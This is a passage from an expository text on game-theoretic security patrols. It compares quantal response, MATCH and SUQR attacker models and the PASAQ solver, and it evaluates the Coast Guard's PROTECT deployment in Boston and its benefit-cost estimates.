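In a zero-sum game, one patrol guards two targets worth 10 and 5. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, he gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. If the target is guarded, both get 0. The patrol guards the target worth 10 with probability c and the other with probability 1 − c, so the defender's expected loss is 10(1 − c) if the attacker chooses the first target and 5c if he chooses the second. When c = 2/3, the expected loss is 3.33 whichever target he chooses. This is the maximin plan and also the SSE.

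Now suppose the defender believes that the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 0.5. At c = 2/3 the targets are equally good for him, so he splits his attacks evenly. Moving one percentage point of coverage to the more valuable target reduces her loss by 0.10 when he attacks that target and increases it by 0.05 when he attacks the other, so the move is worthwhile. As she moves more coverage, he attacks the target worth 5 more often, and once c reaches about 0.71, further moves no longer help her. At that point he attacks the target worth 5 about 58 per cent of the time, and her expected loss is 3.28.

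Against an attacker with λ = 0.5, the quantal response plan reduces the defender's expected loss by less than 2 per cent compared with the maximin plan. An optimal attacker would always strike the target worth 5, and her expected loss would then be 3.56. If she thinks she may face either type, the quantal response plan is better on average only when the chance of an optimal attacker is below about 20 per cent. In a zero-sum game, the maximin plan keeps her expected loss at or below 3.33 whatever mistakes the attacker makes. The quantal response plan gives up that guarantee to try to benefit from those mistakes.

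When the attacker and defender value targets differently, quantal response can make the plan safer instead. In the game with the building (target 1) and the pumping station (target 2), the attacker prefers the building, but the defender loses ten times as much at the station. The table compares three plans for this game, including the best one against an attacker with λ = 1.

| Plan | Coverage of target 1 | Expected loss, optimal attacker | Expected loss, λ = 1 | Expected loss, λ = 0.5 |
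|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Quantal response (λ = 1) | 0.29 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| Maximin | 0.09 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The quantal response plan beats maximin against both the attacker it was designed for and an optimal attacker, but it does worse than maximin if the attacker is much more careless than the defender assumed. The SSE plan does badly against any attacker who makes mistakes. Lowering its coverage of target 1 to 0.66 breaks the tie but only reduces the loss at λ = 1 from 7.0 to 6.8.

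In this game, the defender loses most to an attacker of intermediate rationality, even when she knows his λ and plans for it. Her expected loss is 1.00 against a random attacker, rises to 1.82 when λ is about 0.44, and then falls towards 0.67 as his choices become optimal. A random attacker wastes half his attacks on the pumping station, which she guards all the time. A nearly optimal one goes so reliably to the building that she can keep the patrol there on most days. At λ = 0.44 he attacks the building ten times in eleven, but she can't move the patrol there because the eleventh attack, on the pumping station, would do so much damage. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in games about placing decoys on computer networks, where the most damaging attacker had a λ of about 0.5.

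### How PASAQ finds the plan

Against a quantal response attacker, the defender wants the plan with the highest average D(t), her expected payoff at each target, weighted by how often he attacks there. Writing w(t) for exp(λ × A(t)), she maximises

Σ w(t) × D(t) / Σ w(t).

This is much harder than the problem DOBSS solves. The unknown coverage appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the problem "fractional", and it also appears inside the exponentials. It is also non-convex, so the payoff can have several peaks, and a solver that starts from one plan and keeps making small improvements may get stuck on a low peak.

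The first method, BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), started from many random plans (300 in Yang and colleagues' 2013 study), improved each one step by step, and kept the best result. This doesn't guarantee finding the best possible plan, and the results got worse quickly as the number of targets grew. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe replaced BRQR with PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (2012). PASAQ became the solver for the Boston patrols.

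PASAQ gets rid of the fraction by guessing the answer. Pick a number r and ask whether any plan gives the defender an expected payoff of at least r. Since the weights w(t) are all positive, a plan does so exactly when

Σ w(t) × (r − D(t)) ≤ 0.

The solver looks for the plan that minimizes this sum. If the minimum is zero or less, r is achievable and the next guess is higher. Otherwise the next guess is lower. In the zero-sum example, a payoff of −3.3 is achievable because the sum is −0.23 at c = 0.71, but −3.2 is not achievable because the sum is positive for every c.

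The search starts with a range whose lower limit can be the payoff of any plan and whose upper limit is the defender's largest reward. Each guess is the midpoint of the range, so each answer halves it. In the example, equal coverage gives a payoff of −4.44 and the upper limit is 0, so nine guesses narrow the range to less than 0.01.

Finding the smallest sum is still a non-convex problem, but each term now depends on the coverage of a single target. PASAQ divides that coverage, which runs from 0 to 1, into K equal pieces. Within each piece, it replaces the curve with a straight line joining the curve's values at the two ends. The solver must fill the pieces in order. A yes-or-no variable records whether a piece is full, and the next piece must stay empty until it is. Otherwise, the solver could first fill whichever piece had the most favourable slope.

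The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the same type of problem that DOBSS produces, and standard software can solve it. To include fixed patrol routes, the planner lists the feasible patrols and requires the coverage to be a weighted average of what they protect, which is just another linear condition.

With K = 10, PASAQ would choose c = 0.7 in the zero-sum example, since its best plan lies at the end of a piece. The expected loss would be 3.281, compared with the best possible 3.277. With K = 5, the nearest choices are 0.6 and 0.8. PASAQ would choose 0.8, for an expected loss of 3.46, which is worse than under the maximin plan that PASAQ is meant to improve on.

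Yang and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. If δ is the width at which the search stops, the plan's expected payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)δ,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and λ. A planner can therefore get as close to the best plan as she likes by using more pieces and a finer search. The bound is a poor guide to how many pieces she needs, though. C₁ grows exponentially with λ and with the size of the payoffs. In the zero-sum example it is over 100,000, so with ten pieces the theorem only guarantees a plan within about 20,000 of the best, in a game where she can't lose more than 10.

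Tests on random games with up to 1,000 targets provide better evidence. With more than ten pieces, PASAQ did almost as well as GOSAQ, a companion method that is guaranteed to come within δ of the best plan when coverage can move freely between targets. When patrols have to follow set routes, GOSAQ loses this guarantee and its running time grows exponentially with the number of targets. PASAQ solved games with set routes, 200 targets and 12,000 possible patrols in under four minutes.

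PASAQ was still limited in practice because it handled only one type of attacker, whereas ARMOR had handled several, and because it needed a complete list of the possible patrols (Yang, 2012, *Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*).

### Testing the plans on people

Whether this helps depends on how real people choose. In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment much like the pirate one, again with three guards and eight gates, but this time every player saw the exact coverage. There were seven payoff tables with five plans for each, and all 40 players faced all 35 combinations in random order. They learned their results only at the end, so they could not adjust along the way. Players started with $8, won or lost 10 cents a point, and earned about $14.10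 on average.

The quantal response plan needed a value for λ, which the experimenters estimated from the COBRA data by maximum likelihood, picking the λ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood has a single peak, so there is no risk of settling on the wrong value. At this λ, the model's attackers have the same average expected payoff as the real players. λ therefore measures how much expected payoff people lose through mistakes overall, and two groups that make quite different mistakes could have the same λ.

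Two of the other plans used prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and feel a loss a little more than twice as strongly as an equal gain. With standard settings, a 10 per cent chance counts as about 18 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 74 per cent. BRPT assumes that the attacker always picks the gate that looks best to him under these distortions. RPT adds a margin for error, as COBRA does. The remaining two plans came from DOBSS and COBRA.

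An and colleagues report that the quantal response plan gave the defender a higher average payoff than both DOBSS and COBRA in all seven payoff tables. The difference was statistically significant in five tables against DOBSS and in three against COBRA. In a 2013 study, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with at least 80 players per game, recruited online. They added the maximin plan and a second value of λ, 0.55, fitted to choices by an earlier group of online players. The next table shows the number of payoff tables, out of seven, in which quantal response was significantly better than each rival. The figures for the repeat use λ = 0.55, a 5 per cent significance threshold and the standard settings for prospect theory.

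| Rival plan | How the rival expects the attacker to choose | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | Always the best target | 5 | 6 |
| BRPT | Always the best target after distortion | 7 | 7 |
| COBRA | Any target within a margin of the best | 3 | 5 |
| RPT | Any target within a margin, after distortion | 3 | 3 |
| Maximin | Possibly any target | Not tested | 7 |

Quantal response performed best overall, but much of the improvement seems to come from not relying on a single predicted target. Prospect theory did worst when the plan assumed that the attacker would choose the predicted gate. Adding a margin, which gives RPT, improved its results in all seven tables of the first experiment and brought it closest to quantal response. Part of the gap between quantal response and DOBSS also arises because DOBSS assumes that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. In the computer-network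 games of Rahman and colleagues, the quantal response and SSE plans were nearly identical for moderately rational attackers, and ties accounted for most of the difference in results.

Hedging can't be the whole explanation. Maximin hedges against everything, yet it lost in all seven tables because it ignores which gates people prefer. COBRA takes some account of these preferences, but its sharp cut-off causes problems. In one table, players could gain only 1 point at one gate and would lose 10 if caught. COBRA and RPT treated that gate as outside the margin and guarded it at most 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points whenever they found it unguarded. Quantal response never rules a target out completely, so it is less exposed to unexpected choices like this.

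The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The experimenters generated 1,000 random payoff tables, discarded those in which the competing methods gave similar plans, and picked four of the seven tables from the roughly 250 that remained. This is a sensible way to tell methods apart, but it exaggerates how much the choice of method matters in a typical game. In the first experiment, the results were closer in the other three tables, which came from the COBRA experiments and for which the methods gave more similar plans. The experimenters also left out zero-sum games, so the results don't show whether people make enough mistakes for quantal response to improve the plan in a game like the one with targets worth 10 and 5.

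The exact value of λ seems not to have mattered much. In the repeat, the plans computed with λ = 0.76 and λ = 0.55 performed about equally well. But both values came from people playing for small sums on the same scale of payoffs, so the result is little help to a planner whose attackers may be far more careful.

### How well the formula fits

Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) raised a more basic objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game (one given by a table of payoffs) if the analyst can freely choose the error distribution. This remains true even under strong restrictions on the errors. A good fit to one game's data is therefore no evidence for the general theory, because no data could have contradicted it.

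The logit with a single λ is much easier to refute. It implies that a target with a higher expected payoff always gets more attacks, and the same λ has to work in every game. The tests above were also stricter than a check of fit, since they used plans computed in advance and players whose choices had not been used to estimate λ. They were a weaker test of whether λ carries over to new games, because the estimate of 0.55 came from choices in the same seven payoff tables that the repeat used.

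Yang and colleagues also checked the predictions against the actual choices. The gate that quantal response rated most likely was wrong for 67 per cent of choices, the same as for the optimal-attacker model, because changing λ alters how widely the attacks are spread but never which target ranks first. Quantal response was much better at predicting how attacks were shared among the gates. The distance between predicted and actual shares was 0.22, compared with 0.76 for the optimal attacker, although that measure heavily penalises any model that puts all the attacks on one gate. A planner needs the shares because she has to divide her patrols before she knows where the attack will come.

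The players also consistently departed from the formula by attacking the gate with the least coverage more often than its expected payoff would justify. Yang and colleagues added a second parameter to capture this, and the fitted value roughly doubled the weight of the least-guarded gate. They then compared plans with and without the parameter on four new payoff tables. In two of them, the plain quantal response plan put its lowest coverage on a gate where the defender lost at least 6 points if an attack succeeded. More than 10 per cent of players attacked that gate, and the new plan, which guarded it more heavily, did significantly better. In the other two tables, the least-guarded gate mattered little to the defender, and the plans performed about equally well.

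## The Port of Boston and what its field evaluation showed

The US Coast Guard began scheduling boat patrols in the Port of Boston with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) in April 2011. An and colleagues designed it to compute its plans with PASAQ against a quantal response attacker. Researchers could estimate λ in the laboratory from thousands of recorded choices, but the port had no comparable record of terrorists choosing between targets, so the designers had to set λ without data. The Coast Guard also had to judge the new patrols without seeing an attack.

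### Areas, activities and schedules

The Coast Guard considered every US port for the trial and chose Boston for its relatively simple geography and mix of critical infrastructure, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. The trial involved five to ten response boats and a cutter (*From airports to ocean* (2011)).

At first the designers let a patrol travel between almost any two targets. They would have needed travel times for hundreds of pairs, and the boat crews felt micromanaged. The method also did not account for a crew often being able to watch several targets at once. So the designers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol starts and ends at the base area, moves only between neighbouring areas, and must finish within a time limit. In each area the crew queries, observes or passes through.

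Longer activities protect better, so PROTECT gives each activity an effectiveness, the probability that it stops an attack on a target in that area. Suppose the defender gains 150 for stopping an attack and loses 50 for missing it. An activity with effectiveness 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50, or 50. A target's coverage becomes the average effectiveness of the plan's patrols at that target. If half the patrols pass a bridge with effectiveness 0.2, a quarter stop there with effectiveness 0.8, and the rest stay away, the bridge's coverage is 0.3. The formulae for A(t) and D(t) still apply.

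This average leaves out timing. Patrols last an hour in one of An and colleagues' examples and four hours in another, so a given bridge has no boat near it for most of the day. An attacker on the shore could wait for the boat to leave. PROTECT assumes that he picks a target from the long-run frequencies and does not react to what he sees on the day. An and colleagues leave real-time surveillance to future work, and modeling the attacker as fallible instead of optimal does not address it.

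The number of possible schedules grows very quickly with the time limit. PROTECT shortens the list by merging schedules that visit the same areas, in any order, and have the same best activity in each. It also drops any schedule if another is at least as good in every area and better in at least one. Shieh, An and colleagues, in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, report that for patrols of up to 90 minutes this cut the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes and the running time from 30 to 11 seconds. The full list was too large to use for longer patrols.

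Dropping the weaker schedules can slightly increase the defender's expected loss against a quantal response attacker. Suppose that λ is 1.5, the game is zero-sum, and one target is worth 3 to the attacker and another 0. If the defender guards the second target less, so that it is worth 0.5, the second target draws a few attacks away from the first, and her expected loss falls from 2.97 to 2.94. The effect is probably small in practice because unattractive targets draw so few attacks.

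Once PASAQ has found the probabilities, PROTECT draws a schedule, puts the areas in a random feasible order and picks a random hour to start. This randomness had to be explained to users, one of whom suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. With one patrol a day and 24 equally likely hours, about two hours should have no patrol starts over 60 days by chance.

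### Zero-sum payoffs and the case for quantal response

A contracted risk-analysis company valued each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause. The defender's payoffs ran from −10 to 5 and the attacker's from −5 to 10. In the airport programs, the two sides could value outcomes differently. PROTECT's designers instead made the game zero-sum to avoid having to find out how attackers' values differ from the Coast Guard's. They called this a first step, and the Coast Guard proposed to relax the assumption later.

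An and colleagues say that Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers prompted them to replace their model of an optimal attacker with quantal response. They chose quantal response because it had done best in the seven-table experiment.

Neither reason applies very well to a zero-sum game. In such a game, the DOBSS plan is also the maximin plan, which already protects the defender against any mistake the attacker makes, and a defender who uses a quantal response plan loses that guarantee. The seven-table experiment had left out zero-sum games, so it could not show whether losing the guarantee was worthwhile in Boston.

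### Choosing λ without attack data

The designers ruled out the two extremes, a random attacker and an optimal one. They then looked at the quantal response formula's predictions for Boston's payoffs, which spread attacks almost evenly over the targets at λ = 0.5 and concentrate them on a single target at λ = 4. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested allowing for a broad range, so the designers chose 0.5 to 4. One extra point of expected payoff makes a target 1.6 times as likely to be attacked at λ = 0.5 and 55 times as likely at λ = 4.

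PASAQ takes a single λ, so the designers had to pick one from this range. For each of several values, they computed the best plan and its average payoff against attackers whose λ was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 4. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average, so PROTECT uses that value.

The λ value of 1.5 is the setting that works best on average if the range is right and every value in it is equally likely, not an estimate of how carefully terrorists choose. More than 70 per cent of that range lies above 1.5, so the designers gave most of the weight to fairly careful attackers. If they had treated each doubling of λ as equally likely, about half the weight would have fallen below 1.4, and a different setting might have performed best. A plan with the best average can also do badly at one end of the range. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ "a complex issue" and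 list it as future work.

The procedure was still more careful than taking over the value of 0.76 fitted to students.

### Simulations against DOBSS

An and colleagues compared the quantal response plan for λ = 1.5 with the DOBSS plan, using Boston's payoffs and attackers whose λ ranged from 0 to 6. They also tested random patrols and a plan designed for an attacker who chooses at random. Both did well at λ = 0 but quickly became much worse as λ rose. The quantal response plan beat the DOBSS plan over what An and colleagues call the range of interest.

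It could not have beaten maximin at every λ, because no plan beats maximin against a precise enough attacker in a zero-sum game. In the earlier game with targets worth 10 and 5, a plan computed for λ = 1.5 covers the first target with probability 0.68, compared with 0.67 under maximin. Against an attacker with λ = 0.5, the defender's expected loss is 3.30 under this plan and 3.33 under maximin. Above a λ of about 3.1 maximin is better, and against an optimal attacker the losses are 3.41 and 3.33. These differences are small, but their size in Boston depends on the payoffs of its targets.

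The designers then let things go wrong in three ways, averaging over 200 random samples each time.

| What goes wrong | How the simulation models it | Quantal response plan | DOBSS plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews miss patrols or do extra ones | Each target's coverage shifts by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Payoff falls | Payoff falls further |
| The attacker misjudges the coverage | His belief is off by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Payoff rises | Payoff stays the same or falls |
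| The planner misjudges the attacker's payoffs | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5 | Payoff rises | Payoff rises |

When crews made errors in carrying out the patrols, the quantal response plan beat DOBSS at every λ tested, even against nearly optimal attackers. Ties between targets again explain the result. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's choice among tied targets makes no difference to the defender if the crews carry out the plan exactly, but it can matter when they don't.

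Once coverage drifts, some tied targets end up with less protection than planned, and a careful attacker goes to the weakest. If five targets are tied and the coverage of each shifts at random by up to 0.1 in either direction, the weakest loses 0.067 on average. If stopping an attack there is worth 10 points more than missing it, the defender loses an average of 0.67 points. The quantal response plan usually has only one worst target, whose coverage is as likely to rise as to fall, so errors hurt that plan less.

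This is a real weakness of DOBSS, but the test may exaggerate it somewhat. The simulated attacker responds to the coverage after the error, as if the same targets stayed under-guarded for as long as he watched. If crews miss different patrols each week, much of the error averages out. The DOBSS plan in the test also made no allowance for errors. A planner worried about missed patrols could build them into the plan while still assuming an optimal attacker.

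The other two rows mostly reflect the zero-sum assumption. If an attacker misjudges the coverage or wants something other than the greatest damage, he will sometimes pass over the attack that would hurt the defender most. The simulations did not vary the defender's own payoffs, so they don't show what happens if the risk analysts misjudged the damage from an attack. Because every simulated attacker followed quantal response, the simulations can show how sensitive a plan is to λ but not whether terrorists behave like the formula.

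### What changed in the harbour

The Coast Guard let the designers publish some of its own evaluation, including counts of visits to each patrol area before and after the switch to PROTECT. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another. High-value areas got many visits on some days and few on others. Under PROTECT, the weekly dip disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

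Defense Media Network adds that the patrols exceeded the Coast Guard's required number of visits without using more boat hours or crews, and returned more often to the infrastructure at greatest risk. Station Boston also found it easier to plan rest, training and maintenance because it had 60 days of patrols scheduled in advance.

These are the best-documented results, and they are good evidence that PROTECT made the patrols less predictable. They give no reason to prefer one attacker model to the other, because the comparison is between software and human schedulers. The weekly pattern disappeared because the program drew every day's patrol from the same probabilities, and a DOBSS plan would have removed it too. DOBSS would also have assigned more patrols to valuable targets, though in somewhat different proportions.

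The mock attackers, called the Adversarial Perspective Team, came closer to judging what an attacker would do. The Coast Guard had created the team to look at the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might, taking into account their aims, skills, resources and culture. The team assessed the patrols before and after PROTECT and concluded that they had become a more effective deterrent. An and colleagues give no figures for the improvement.

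The team was not independent. It had helped persuade the designers to adopt quantal response and had trained the boat crews to carry out patrols. Its members presumably also knew which patrols came from the new system. A more useful test would have given them one set of schedules from DOBSS and one from PASAQ, without saying which was which, and asked them to pick targets. That would at least have compared the two attacker models, although the choices would still have come from people imagining they were terrorists.

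The third piece of evidence is that crews reported some illicit activity after PROTECT was introduced, whereas there were no documented reports before. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the patrols had become more effective, which could be true if boats were now in the right places at unexpected times. But the complete absence of earlier reports suggests that crews may also have changed what they looked for or wrote down. Smugglers and trespassers may also choose places quite differently from terrorists. Businesses in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed "to be everywhere, all the time", which is encouraging for deterrence but is little evidence of which targets an attacker would now choose.

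The evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the software because too much changed at once. The Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas, replaced a simple distinction between covered and uncovered places with several patrol activities, and gave the crews new guidance. An and colleagues credit both PROTECT and the guidance for the better patrols. The evaluation did not include a similar port that received only the guidance, which would have helped separate the two effects.

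More time would not have solved the problem, because terrorist attacks on any one port are rare. Suppose a port could expect one attack in 50 years and better patrols halved that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack would rise from 82 to 90 per cent. Either ten quiet years or a single attack would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the patrols worked. Attackers may also move to another port. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, warns that planners should treat terrorist risk as dynamic, because groups respond to the defences they meet. Researchers later ran field tests in wildlife parks, where attacks are frequent.

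### Valuing attacks that did not happen

The US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless wanted to know what it had gained from funding this research. In 2016 it turned to CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had also supported the development of ARMOR and PROTECT. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, using 2017 dollars.

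| Program | Attacker model | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Optimal | $1.75 million | $530 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | Quantal response | $0.71 million | $36 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | Optimal | $1.06 million | $29 million | $28 |

The table does not show which attacker model works best, because the programs protect different things and the analysts measured their benefits in different ways.

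*Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) assumes that the airport needed four teams without ARMOR and two with it. With a quarter of the work paid at overtime rates, this saves $3.03 million a year in wages. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. The total over ten years is $31.8 million, and about 95 per cent of it comes from halving the teams.

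The estimate is therefore only as good as the claim that two teams with ARMOR provide as much security as four without it. The designers' earlier result that three dog teams could outperform six came from the game model. If the staffing claim has the same basis, the estimate also assumes an optimal attacker, even though it looks like a calculation about pay.

PROTECT used the same number of boats and crews as before, so it saved no wages. Maya classes its benefit as a reduction in vulnerability at the same cost, over six years of past use and four of expected future use. This is much harder to establish than a saving in wages. The conventional formula, as Nieman Watchdog gives it, multiplies three numbers: the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Boston's risk analysts had estimated the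 losses, but the field evaluation provided neither of the other two numbers.

Any rough estimate of PROTECT's benefit depends heavily on the assumed frequency of successful attacks. If a successful attack cost $1 billion, PROTECT removed a fifth of the risk, and the port could otherwise expect such an attack about once in 55 years, the benefit would be about $3.6 million a year, ignoring discounting. If the attack were expected once in 550 years instead, the benefit would be about $360,000 a year. We cannot tell from what happened in Boston between 2011 and 2017 which frequency is closer to the truth.

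Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, try to avoid this difficulty for ARMOR and IRIS. They argue that "given the rationality assumption", an analyst can value a relative increase in security without knowing how secure the airport or flight was to begin with. The assumption probably concerns the agency buying the security, not the attacker. A rational agency would keep adding patrols until the last dollar bought just a dollar's worth of safety. An analyst could then infer the value of a little more safety from the agency's spending, and a program that provides the same safety with fewer patrols would be worth the cost of the patrols it saves.

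On that reading, the method replaces an unknown probability of attack with the assumption that the agency's budget is the right size. If the government spends too much on air marshals, the method will overvalue IRIS. The same percentage improvement is also worth more to an agency with a larger budget, which may partly explain why IRIS comes out so far ahead. The analyst still has to estimate the percentage, and if that estimate comes from the game, it also depends on the assumption that the attacker is rational. Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge large uncertainties about risk reduction and handle them by trying wide ranges of values.

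The uncertainty is just as clear in *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), which applies the CREATE method to ten products chosen by the Coast Guard. Their combined net benefit has a median of about $385 million, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $54 million and $877 million. That range reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not possible mistakes in the method itself. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues describe estimating a new tool's performance before it arrives as "both challenging and indispensable".

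PROTECT cost only $710,000 and made patrols less predictable with the same boats, so it may well have been worth buying even if its true benefit was a small fraction of the estimate. But that argument supports randomised scheduling in general, and would apply equally to a version of PROTECT that used DOBSS.

### After Boston

The researchers moved on to New York, a larger and more complicated port, in February 2012. That August, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) described PROTECT as still in use in Boston and being tested in New York, Los Angeles and Long Beach before a service-wide release. Los Angeles and Long Beach began using it on 1 February 2013, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013). The Coast Guard's program manager still only hoped for a national release in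 the United States, which has 361 ports.

Public sources do not show whether the national release ever took place or whether any port still uses PROTECT. Maya's estimate counts six years of PROTECT use and four more expected years. CREATE (2025) lists the Coast Guard among the users of a version of ARMOR, but the fact sheet appears to date from July 2019. A later copy of the 2012 description on the U.S. Coast Guard website repeats word for word that Boston uses PROTECT and the other ports are testing it, so it is not evidence of current use.

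## Attackers' subjective weights, and the rival method that only limits losses

PROTECT needed a value for λ, and its designers had no attacks from which to estimate one. In 2012, members of the same research group proposed MATCH, which needs no λ because it doesn't predict how often the attacker makes mistakes. MATCH beat quantal response in tests on people, which raised doubts about whether models of human choice were worth fitting. A year later, MATCH lost to SUQR, a model of human choice that lets the attacker weigh coverage, reward and penalty in his own way. But when the same people played for several weeks, plans based on SUQR could do far worse than maximin, at least until the players had faced a variety of patrol plans.

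### Limiting the loss from a mistake

MATCH assumes that the attacker will probably strike his best target, t*, but it limits what the defender can lose if he strikes another. In Pita, John and colleagues (2012), *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, every target t without full coverage must satisfy

D(t*) − D(t) ≤ β × (A(t*) − A(t)).

The left-hand side is the defender's extra loss if the attacker chooses t instead of t*, and the right-hand side is β times the payoff he gives up. With β = 1, a mistake that lowers his payoff by 2 points can leave hers at most 2 points below what she expected. Among the plans that meet this condition, MATCH chooses the one with the highest D(t*).

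At β = 0, no mistake by the attacker may reduce the defender's payoff, so her worst outcome is as good as under the maximin plan. When β is very large, the condition hardly restricts her, and MATCH gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). For values in between, her protection weakens gradually as the attacker's mistakes get larger, whereas COBRA protects her only against mistakes within its margin.

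In the game with the building (target 1) and the pumping station (target 2), an attacker who picks the station instead of the building gives up 6(1 − c) − 3c, or 6 − 9c. The defender's extra loss is 20c − 2(1 − c), or 22c − 2. With β = 1, her extra loss can't exceed what he gives up, so c is at most 8/31, or about 0.26. At that limit, she expects to lose 1.48 if he strikes the building and 5.16 if he strikes the station.

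This is close to the quantal response plan for λ = 1, which sets c at 0.29. Against an attacker whose true λ is 1, the expected loss is 1.57 for MATCH and 1.56 for the quantal response plan. If his λ is 0.5, the losses are 1.99 and 2.10. In this example, MATCH gets most of the benefit without estimating how careful the attacker is.

MATCH still needs the attacker's payoffs, and β compares them with the defender's, so doubling all the attacker's payoffs would change the plan in the same way as doubling β. Like COBRA's margin, β makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where the result is always the maximin plan. With the zero-sum payoffs that PROTECT used in Boston, MATCH would have produced the same plan as DOBSS.

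### MATCH against quantal response

Pita and colleagues tested the two methods on the eight-gate game with players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 363 players saw the exact coverage of every gate and played 8,823 games in total. They received $1.50 for taking part and gained or lost 15 cents a point on a small sample of their games. Two check games each had one obviously best gate, and the experimenters excluded players who failed to choose it.

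This experiment used 104 payoff tables, while earlier ones had used at most ten. Four came from previous work. The experimenters picked the other 100 from 1,000 random tables, ranging from those where the two methods gave similar plans to those where the plans were very different. They kept β at 1 and set λ at about 0.75.

In the 100 new tables, the defender did significantly better with MATCH in 42 and with quantal response in 6. In the four older tables, the defender did significantly better with MATCH in two, and the other two showed no significant difference. With a 5 per cent threshold, about five of the 100 new tables would show a significant difference by chance, so the six results favouring quantal response are weak evidence that it was better in any table.

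Quantal response's predictions were also poor. A chi-squared test, which checks whether the observed choices could plausibly have come from the predicted probabilities, rejected them in 83 of the 100 tables. A bad value of λ might have been the cause, so Pita and colleagues re-estimated it separately for 15 of the tables that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. In a further test with 41 players, MATCH won eight of these tables and lost none, and the chi-squared test rejected quantal response in all 15. Choosing only tables that MATCH had already won biased the test towards MATCH, but quantal response's predictions should still have improved if λ had been the only problem.

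### What the fitted weights show

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, looked for the fault in the expected payoff itself. To work it out, a player has to multiply two payoffs by two probabilities and add the results, then repeat this for every gate. People may use a rougher rule. Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) keeps the exponential formula but replaces λ × A(t) with

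S(t) = w₁ × c(t) + w₂ × (reward at t) + w₃ × (penalty at t).

The reward is the attacker's payoff at an unguarded target, and the penalty is his negative payoff if a patrol catches him. The probability of an attack on t is proportional to exp(S(t)). A separate λ is unnecessary because multiplying all three weights by the same number has the same effect.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to the choices of 33 players in ten games. If N(t) players attack target t, the log-likelihood is the sum of N(t) × log q(t) over all targets and games, and it again has a single peak. At that peak, the average coverage, reward and penalty at the attacked targets are the same in the model as in the players' choices, whereas quantal response matches only the players' average expected payoff.

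The fitted weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. The coverage weight looks much larger than the others partly because coverage runs only from 0 to 1, while rewards run up to 10. The weights are easier to compare by their effects on the odds that a player picks a gate. The next table shows these effects for a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of −5 and coverage of 3/8, the average when three guards protect eight gates.

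| Change at the gate | Effect on its odds, SUQR | Effect on its odds, quantal response (λ = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more coverage | Down 63% | Down 53% |
| One more point of reward | Up 45% | Up 61% |
| Penalty milder by one point | Up 16% | Up 33% |

At a gate like this, players gave more weight to coverage and less to their possible gains and losses than quantal response implies. This fits the earlier finding that people favored the least-guarded gate too much.

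SUQR can also change which gate ranks first, but changing λ cannot. Suppose gate A has coverage 0.2, reward 3 and penalty −3, and gate B has coverage 0.4, reward 8 and penalty −4. B has the higher expected payoff, 3.2 against 1.8, and under quantal response the attacker is almost three times as likely to choose B as A. Under SUQR, the attacker is 1.3 times as likely to choose A as B.

Because SUQR adds up the three quantities, ten percentage points of coverage deter a player equally whether he has 2 points at stake or 20. This makes little sense as a way of choosing, but SUQR predicted people's choices better than quantal response did. Its predictions passed the chi-squared test on only 51 of 100 payoff tables from the MATCH experiment, but those of quantal response passed on just 8. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the sum didn't improve the predictions, so there was no sign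 that players cared how much they hurt her.

### The rematch

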